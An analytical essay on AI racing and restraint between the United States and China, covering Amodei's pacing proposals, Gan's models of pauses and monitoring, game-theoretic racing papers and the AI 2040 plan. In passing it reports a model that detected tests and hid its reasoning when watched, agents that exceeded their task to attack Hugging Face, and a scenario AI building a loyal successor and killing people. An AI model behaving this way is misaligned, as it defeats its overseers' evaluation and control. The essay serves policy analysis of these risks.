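OpenAI's experience with its Astra model is less encouraging. The company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Better tests probably take longer than a few weeks to invent, which is a reason for a longer pause, but a longer pause would have ended in the same way if OpenAI had been free to release the model whatever the tests showed. A slowdown therefore needs a condition that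 a developer must meet before it speeds up again.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei made the best-known case for spending time on safety in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. His position had hardened because AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and because OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it added a year or two before models reached critical capabilities and companies used that time for alignment.

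He proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with other countries, including China.

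The size of the lead limits the second step. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to provide "breathing room". But he puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, less than the year or two he hopes for. A one-year slowdown might just be possible, because a follower that relies on copying needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests. Two years would require a much longer lead or China's participation.

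In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei says Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it also now waits 14 days before using that model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the period, Freedom Bunker reports. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

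The waiting period would delay research only a little today but much more during a takeoff. Suppose a company's current model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would make it twice as fast. Waiting 75 days to use the new model would then set research back by about 11 days. If the new model would instead raise research from two to six times the speed without AI, the same wait would set it back by 50 days.

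Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given how close Anthropic's American rivals are. Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks, because it is continuing smaller-scale work that should recover part of the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had told investors in October, shortly before it listed its shares, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn, and it alone decides when the delay ends. It may have lost more of its lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei says used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

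A law would deal with some of these problems and create others. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could halt it, and expects the largest companies to write the rules. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, and he promises to stop if that turns out to be wrong. Zvi, who supports much of the proposal, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was mistaken, and extra time is worth much less if nobody knows what result would count as failure.

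### Why a single company rarely goes first

In February 2026, Anthropic had done nearly the opposite. It dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under that policy, a company in a close race would continue development however dangerous its next model might be. A pledge in June applied only if every rival also slowed down. The November delay is a real change because it depends on neither a significant lead nor a promise from anyone else, although a six-week delay is much easier to offer than an open-ended pause.

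The February policy makes sense for a company acting alone. If the company holds back a model, its rivals can release better ones and win its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Each company can then cite the others as a reason to continue, and none slows down even if all would prefer to. A limit on every American developer would remove this problem.

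### Plans for different amounts of time

Ryan Greenblatt sorts safety strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they provide.

| Plan | Where the time comes from | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | A leading company uses its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support from its leaders | Very little, with limited compute |

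Plan C ends in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which people pass the work of making later AI safe to AI systems they have come to trust. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, with even less political will than Plan D. His personal estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, so he thinks a lot depends on political will.

Current leads are short for these plans. The one to three years in Plan B is longer than the current American lead over China, so the US government would have to slow down both China and American companies. Plan C assumes that one company has a lead over the others, but Anthropic and OpenAI are so close together that either one's lead would be at the bottom of the plan's range or below it.

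The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how much could depend on a short lead. In October 2027, researchers at the leading American company find signs that its newest model is misaligned, while China is about two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, the model designs a successor loyal to itself, and within a few years AI has killed nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts the model down, goes back to an older one and brings in outside researchers. The government also transfers computing power from other American companies to the leader, which helps it stay ahead while it builds a safer system.

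Both endings start with the same lead and differ because of how the committee uses it. The happier ending illustrates the argument for spending a lead but is not evidence for it, because the scenario assumes that a few months would be enough to solve the problem. The scenario does not recommend that ending as a plan. The AI Futures Project has since proposed a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China, according to Semafor's *View*.

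### When to spend the months

Many safety researchers would rather spend extra time late than early, because capable models are useful to study and as research assistants. Amodei gives a similar reason for not signing the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises rough working notes for a company following Plan C, favours accepting some risk earlier to save time for the handoff.

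The case for spending the months early is that knowledge gained now protects every later model, while a pause late in takeoff leaves people living with a more dangerous one. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the two considerations into one model. The chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI is

(*danger of using the current model* + *danger of building a stronger one*) × *e*^(−*S*)

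where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause removes the danger of building a stronger model but not the danger of using the current one. It also lets *S* grow. A month's delay therefore reduces the total danger by about

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the knowledge that researchers gain in the month, *A* is the danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of standing still for the month. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*).)

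Gan applies this to an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a judgment from the AI Futures Project. At the start, *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's delay is worth 0.117. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The value of delay falls as takeoff proceeds and becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is already very dangerous, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

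Three quarters of the danger in this model comes in the last three months of takeoff, because Gan assumed that the upper half of the capability scale holds three quarters of the danger and that AI passes through that half in about three months. These assumptions make it look as if an early pause adds very little danger, since the first AI that can automate coding is almost harmless in the model. If early models are already dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests they might be, waiting with them adds more.

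The benefit of a pause also depends on an assumption about research. Gan chose the value of *m* so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a system of independently assessed risk limits. The model therefore can't tell us that a year would be enough. It can show what happens if the guess about research is wrong:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a 12-month pause at the start |
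|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 40% |
| Half as productive | 57% |
| No use at all | 76% |

The last two rows apply Gan's formula with different values of *m* and keep the full-speed risk at 75%. A useless pause adds only about one percentage point of risk, because the model in use during the pause is so weak. Its main drawback would be the lost lead. Readers who think 75% is far too high can scale the result down. If the full-speed risk were 25%, the same pause with productive research would lower the risk to about 10%.

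Gan also asks when a later pause would be better. In this version, the company moves its capability-research compute into safety work during a 12-month pause, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15% if the pause comes at the start. Making safety research three times as productive by the end of takeoff doesn't change the best date. If half the earlier knowledge also becomes useless as models change, the best date moves to month 9.2. The pause then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 if it starts immediately, so on these assumptions the date matters far less than whether the pause takes place.

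A late pause is also harder to time. A government that needed two months to recognise the danger and agree on a response would miss most of the last three months, the period it had been saving its lead for. A pause at the start of takeoff is easier to time because automated coding would be a relatively visible milestone. Unless that milestone has already been reached, such a pause would still come later than any slowdown in 2026, so Amodei may consider "early" in Gan's model to be late.

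Some people want to speed up now to build a lead they can use later for safety work. That works only if stronger models make safety research much more productive. Suppose American companies reach some level of capability six months sooner than planned, and China gets there three months sooner because it learns from them. The American lead has grown by three months. If the Americans then spend those three months on safety, they still move past that level three months sooner than if they had never sped up. They have less time in total, although they spend more of it with capable models to study. Chip controls avoid this problem because they lengthen the lead without making dangerous AI arrive sooner.

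### What slowing down would cost in months of lead

Ordinary safety rules would hardly affect the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If each tenfold step is worth the same amount of time, a rule that used up 1% of American compute would shorten the lead by two or three days, and one that used up 10% would shorten it by two and a half weeks to a month. Alexander thinks the effect is so small that even its direction is uncertain. His argument covers rules that add costs, such as testing and reporting, but not a rule that forbids training for six months.

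ChinaTalk considers two stronger policies. The first restricts what developers can use, for example by limiting their compute or the automation of their research. This would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability needs a multiple of the previous compute. On the Institute for Progress's figures, halving American compute would give up one doubling, or about 3.25 months, eventually shrinking the American lead from 6.5 months to a little over three. The lead would shrink less if China also gained less from copying. Cutting compute to a quarter of its current level could use up the whole lead.

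The second policy makes developers wait longer before releasing finished models. Suppose China gains six months by learning from American models. If American companies keep each model private for six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months of fresh material, so the real gap between the countries may not change. The gap between their released models would shrink for a while, which could alarm politicians. But the companies would keep building, so release delays do little to reduce the danger that AI takes off inside a company before anyone outside has seen it.

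| Measure | Rough cost in lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules that use 1% of compute | 2–3 days |
| A 75-day wait before using a new model for research, at today's speeds | About 11 days per model |
| Safety rules that use 10% of compute | 2½ weeks to a month |
| Anthropic's training delay, if every American company copied it | Up to 6 weeks |
| Half of all compute given up | Up to 3.25 months |
| Six-month delay in releases | Perhaps none |

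A leader that slows down can also do better than one that stops. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the follower never overtakes if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. When speeds are constant, the capability gap settles at

(*leader's speed* − *follower's own speed*) ÷ *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Take a follower six months behind that gets half its speed from copying. If the leader slows to three quarters of its former speed, the lead shrinks gradually from six months towards four. Over two years, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain six months and the country gives up at most two months of lead. The exchange is this favourable only while the follower depends heavily on copying and can't add chips faster than the leader.

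The Institute for Progress's contributors to Noahpinion give qualified support to slowing down. They would first define the level of automated AI research that poses severe risks. If developers crossed it, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading existing AI. This would postpone the downsides of slowing down until there was clearer evidence of danger. The contributors aren't sure that the benefits would exceed the harm, particularly if officials regulated badly, but they think the government has to prepare now to have the option later.

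### What happens if the rival keeps racing

A slowdown by the leading country can make the world more dangerous even when that country stays ahead. Gan uses a two-country model to test several policies against a follower that starts six months behind, never slows down, and learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. The table gives the chance of catastrophe from either country's AI.

| Leader's policy | Risk if the danger ends when one country finishes takeoff | Risk if both complete takeoff | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
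|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% | 0 |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |

If the leader were alone, the last two policies would reduce the risk from 75% to 68% and 65%. With a racing follower, they increase it, because they slow the leader most towards the end of takeoff. The follower then has time to almost catch up, so two countries rather than one have extremely dangerous AI. A pause at the start takes effect while both countries' models are still fairly weak.

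This is a reason to worry about Amodei's waiting period, which also restricts the use of new models in research and would hold companies back most when AI is improving fastest. But it can't be used to predict how his proposal would turn out, because companies in Gan's companion paper on domestic rules use models from 21 months earlier, a delay at least seven times as long as Amodei's. A shorter wait would give the follower less time to catch up.

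The risks depend heavily on what happens after the leader completes its takeoff. The first column applies if a country with AI better than any human expert can make its rival's AI harmless, perhaps by stopping the project or giving it a safe system. That is close to a decisive strategic advantage, which the plans for winning a race do not explain well. In the second column, the follower completes its own takeoff, and a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk with the pause would be 47%. A leader that uses its lead to work on safety therefore has a strong reason to share its safety results with its rival, even while keeping its methods for improving capabilities secret.

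Moving compute from customers to safety doesn't shorten the lead. In the first column, it lowers the risk from 80% to 57%. That isn't as good as a pause, but a company could do it without worrying about China, if its shareholders accepted the lost revenue.

These percentages rest on assumed levels of danger and on the AI Futures Project's judgments about takeoff, so small differences between them mean little. The point about timing is more reliable. If danger rises steeply with capability and the rival won't slow down, a policy that brings the two countries level at high capability is worse than one that uses the same number of months at low capability.

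### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a longer lead would ever persuade Washington to slow down. On a visit there, Qian heard several people say that the United States should tighten chip controls and stop distillation so that it would be comfortable slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when asked "How far ahead is far ahead?" Chinese models have been months behind throughout the past year, yet people have kept saying that China is catching up or about to win.

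Qian blames this partly on people's habit of switching to another measure whenever the models themselves look reassuring. They cite China's electricity supply, its returning researchers and its stores of data. China has about twice America's electricity supply but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing. Some famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China has huge stores of data, but developers in both countries train mainly on the same internet, and the best recent gains have come from specialised data that Chinese companies still have to buy. Qian thinks few of these advantages could change the frontier during a slowdown. If people remain anxious anyway, they can always argue against a limit on speed by saying "get ahead first".

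This is a serious objection to lengthening the lead now and slowing down later. A six-month lead could grow to twelve, and the people who thought six months was too short might then ask for 24. They would have some reasonable grounds, since estimates of the lead differ by several months, China could have models that outsiders haven't seen, and a theft could erase the whole lead overnight. An official who underestimates China will also get more blame than one who delays a safety rule.

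According to Zvi, Amodei replies that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Zvi goes further and doubts that China would advance the frontier very far if it did catch up. If ChinaTalk's conclusion is right, a slowdown also requires a smaller lead, because China would slow down somewhat too. These replies answer the fear that any delay means defeat, but they leave open when a slowdown should begin.

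The thresholds proposed by the Institute for Progress's researchers avoid Qian's question because they depend on what American AI can do, not on how far behind China is. The lead would still limit how long a slowdown could last, but nobody would have to agree that the lead was comfortable before starting one. Lawmakers could also choose measures that take less time than even a pessimistic estimate of the lead. Safety rules that use 10% of compute shorten the lead by a month at most, and a six-week training delay shortens it by no more than six weeks, so a country four months ahead could do both and still be ahead. Slowing down for a full year would be reckless for that country unless its rival agreed to stop too.

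## How rivals respond to racing and restraint

A year-long slowdown is much less risky if the rival is in no hurry, which depends partly on the rival's own timeline. A government that expects no breakthrough before 2040 has little reason to spend heavily on reaching one by 2030. It may change its mind if it sees another country racing, either because that country seems to know something or because coming second begins to look dangerous. A country that races because it fears a rival can therefore cause that rival to start racing.

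The risk of provoking a rival into racing matters less if the rival is likely to race anyway. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, this risk can make racing a mistake if the rival would probably have held back, but not if it was already more than two-thirds likely to race.

### Whether China is racing

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, encourages researchers to explore ways of developing 通用人工智能. Some readers translate this as "artificial general intelligence", while others think "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is closer. The commitment is weak under either translation, because the plan only encourages exploration. According to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and takes up less than half a sentence of the 140-page document.

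Some American analysts see a much stronger Chinese commitment to AGI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top-priority project within the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with money from the city government and the science ministry. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes AGI as a goal that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese companies, institutes and the national government. CSET's older study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, found many credible scholars working under a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage".

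Others look at what China emphasises in practice. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that Beijing cares more about long-term development than about superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers seldom discuss AGI as a turning point in history, though DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu do. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission and has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The believer replies that this is diplomatic rhetoric, and that Huawei, which designs China's AI chips, had a prime position at a meeting with Xi Jinping.

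The sceptic has the better case about China's government. A state can support an AGI institute for decades without expecting results soon, and China shows no sign of a national crash programme. American spending is also much larger. Brookings puts this year's AI spending by four American technology giants at $650 billion, while Wu's roadmap to superintelligence involved just over $53 billion. But some leading Chinese companies want to build AGI, and the government could quickly adopt their aim if it saw a takeoff beginning abroad. The chance that China will race therefore seems fairly low at present but quite sensitive to what the United States does, and provoking a rival does the most harm under those conditions.

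Chinese officials also have reasons to distrust an American call for pacing. Fudan University lists, as background to a meeting in May 2026, a White House memorandum accusing groups in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, a bill to tighten allied controls on chipmaking equipment, and Anthropic's *2028* paper. Ding's remark suggests that Beijing might welcome a calmer contest, but under Amodei's version of pacing, the United States would slow down while chip controls keep China behind. Officials who regard that as containment have little reason to slow down in return.

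### Why competitors give up safety

Two competitors who both fear a catastrophe may still take more risk than either would alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains how, using a model of teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a given level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm.

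Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, one is ahead by 0.3, and each thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe. The weaker team has nothing to lose by risking a catastrophe, so it is willing to cut its safety to zero. The stronger team then sets its safety level at 0.3, because any more would let the other team win. The result is a 70% chance of catastrophe. If the teams disliked defeat only half as much, the weaker one would be less willing to take risks, and the stronger one could raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win.

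Now suppose that neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and defeat is again as bad as catastrophe, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If they learn their abilities before choosing, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, which averages a third. Knowing the abilities therefore raises the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is barely ahead cuts safety to stay there, a risk it would have less reason to take if it didn't know its position.

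Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this an information hazard and infer from the earlier model that additional competitors make restraint harder. The result about information gives some reason to worry about ever more precise comparisons of American and Chinese models, especially when the two are close. It doesn't justify secrecy in general, because teams in the model cannot make agreements or respond when they see another team slow down.

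### When both sides would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In their game, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. A country that pauses can still win, but it develops more slowly and keeps its AI under control. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, with terrible results for both countries. The best choice depends on four parameters:

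- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if losing is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, compares a catastrophe with the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how reliably the more capable country wins.

If *W* is 1, a *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. When the rival pauses, a country does best to pause too if

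*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

where *s* is 0.85, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, *B* is (1 − *s*)/*σ*, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. When the rival races, *s*(*e*^*B* − 1) replaces the middle factor. That makes the threshold higher in the cases below, because a country that pauses alone gives its rival an advantage.

The game has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to, so they could end up both pausing or both racing. In "Subversion" the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. The table applies the formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing.

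| Countries | Outcome | *C* when *σ* = 0.1 | *C* when *σ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Preemption | below 1.6 | below 0.8 |
| Equal | Trust | 1.6–8.9 | 0.8–2.2 |
| Equal | Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 2.2 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 | Preemption | below 1.4 | below 0.7 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 | Subversion | 1.4–3.6 | 0.7–1.6 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 | Safe Harmony | above 3.6 | above 1.6 |

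More uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing then raises a country's odds of winning by less. A country that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by 4.5 when *σ* is 0.1 but only doubles them when *σ* is 0.2, while the 15% risk stays the same. A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal countries can agree to pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, even when *σ* is 0.1.

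Somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins. They interpret it instead as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. On that reading, countries that are sure it is achievable will race, while moderate doubt allows them to pause. The two kinds of uncertainty are related, since a country that knows what superintelligence requires can judge better whether a bit more speed will be enough to win. If this knowledge improves as transformative AI approaches, short timelines make a pause harder unless fear of losing control grows too.

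The researchers think that fear is growing. They cite open letters from scientists, polls of the American public, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. These are little guide to the views of the few people in Washington and Beijing who would decide. Two of the researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The formulas are still useful because they show how severe leaders would have to consider a catastrophe to choose restraint. An official who considers losing control only slightly worse than Chinese domination will race in most of these cases.

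### Being able to see a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model to study why two companies in this position might fail to stop, and they suggest that it may also apply to countries.

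The two companies start with equally advanced technology and advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of disaster comes from developing AI, not from using it, and depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both companies stop, there is no further danger, and they keep earning money from what they have built.

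If each company can immediately see when the other stops, competition leads them to develop AI further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. A company stops when another step would no longer raise its profits by more than it raises the risk, assuming that its rival does not advance. For example, if another month of development would increase profits by 3%, the company continues if that month carries a 2% risk of disaster and stops once the risk reaches 3%. It can safely stop there because its rival will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue alone.

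The limit may not be safe for anyone else. A company in this model counts a disaster only as the loss of its own future profits, so it treats human extinction as no worse than going out of business. Governments presumably care about more than a company's profits, so they should want to stop earlier.

If a company takes too long to detect that its rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs, even though each would prefer that both stop. Fast enough detection prevents this, and the companies then overshoot the limit by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

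Trust also matters because a company may suspect that its rival will never stop. If it thinks this is likely enough, both companies race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, they almost always stop, and making a reckless rival ten times less likely makes an endless race between two sensible companies about a hundred times less likely. American claims that China will race whatever happens could therefore help cause a race if officials in both countries believe them.

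Better monitoring doesn't always help rivals agree to stop. When a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At a moderate level of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can break an agreement to stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it.

These results seem to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's because the two models concern different kinds of information. Knowing exactly how capable a rival is can encourage a team to cut back on safety, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it easier to stop too. A good agreement would reveal as much as possible about whether each country was keeping its promises, and less about how close the race would be if they broke them. This is hard to arrange because inspectors who examine training runs will learn a lot about both.

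### How long a pause could last

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies stop permanently. Governments are more likely to agree to a temporary pause, during which they keep building data centres. Gan models a 36-month pause of this kind between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both halt capabilities work and continue safety research, but either could secretly break the agreement.

If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. This response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the window is 12 months when the pause begins. The payoffs for each country are:

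| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A cheat who isn't caught in time gets 3.2, and cooperating yields about 2.5. Cheating is therefore no better than cooperating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. If inspectors average *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383 to reach that threshold. A 12-month window requires at least 0.032 findings a month.

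Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so a country will accept monitoring only if *m* is at most 0.056. At that limit, the window has to be at least 6.9 months to deter cheating.

The follower accumulates chips during the pause, so it would catch up faster if it cheated later. This leaves less time to detect cheating and makes the required monitoring more expensive, even though neither country's AI has improved.

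| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost exceeds the gain after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible through month 31.8. The agreement may still hold after that, because too little of the 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader restarts, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice the original amount, the countries never agree to pause.

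Other changes matter almost as much. The last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up sooner, so a pause could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, makes cooperation more valuable and keeps it workable until month 25.5.

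Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. In the game, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's separate simulation of takeoff the chance is 80%, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter anyone. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed in the simulation is set to 25%, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement ends almost immediately. Such an agreement works best when both governments think a race would be very dangerous but not hopeless.

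If deterrence failed and a country cheated, it would have a 68% chance of success at the minimum level of monitoring. Reducing that to 10% at the start would take about six times as much monitoring, far more than the countries would pay for in the example.

However, the game may exaggerate what a follower would gain by cheating, because it treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes takeoff first. The follower therefore has little reason to cheat if completing takeoff first is what matters, but good reason if a temporary advantage would allow a devastating cyberattack.

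### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and assumes that the American government makes wise decisions and that China behaves as it would in real life.

The two countries reach their agreement in 2029 and let AI advance under a shared ceiling until it matches top human experts in about 2035. They then pause for five years and use those systems to work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would forbid AI research from accelerating into an intelligence explosion, make developers publish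 their methods, let other companies and countries catch up, and make sure they could reverse the build-up of computing power if the deal collapsed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how inspectors would prevent cheating. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. They would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and from the size and power consumption of large data centres. The countries would then move these chips to sites where each could check what the other was running. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

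In Gan's model, this system would considerably slow a cheating country's efforts to catch up with the leader. The model assumes that a country needs four times as much compute to double the speed of its research, so a cheat with 1.5% of its chips would do its own research at about an eighth of the normal speed. If it could still copy the leader as well as before, it would take about 26 months to catch up instead of 12, according to the constant-speed version of the formula. New chips would go to monitored sites, so the hidden project shouldn't speed up much over time. The estimate depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips and on how well the cheat can copy. Plan A would make copying easier by requiring developers to publish their methods.

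A country could also leave the agreement openly and take back its monitored chips. Kokotajlo warns that it might then have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began, which would make the new race faster than the one the deal prevented. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy what the other has built since the agreement. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could threaten them without attacking the owner's territory.

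By then, however, destroying the data centres would wreck a country's economy. The scenario has only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37, with income from AI supporting everyone else. A government might therefore hesitate to let its rival destroy them or to carry out the threat itself. If so, the deal would have left both sides with a large stock of compute and no reliable way to remove it.

Monitoring chips doesn't stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms, which could eventually make a small hidden project dangerous. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted restrictions on publishing such discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that the restrictions might help but would also make it harder for the public to judge risks. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress and rely on more compute instead, but the added compute would make a breakdown of the plan dangerous.

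Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept an enforced tie in AI because it is currently behind, and *A short summary of AI 2040* infers that a deal would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the concessions Beijing most wants, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A larger American lead therefore makes China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing. Washington would make the concessions Beijing wants only if it feared losing control of its own AI more than it valued staying ahead.

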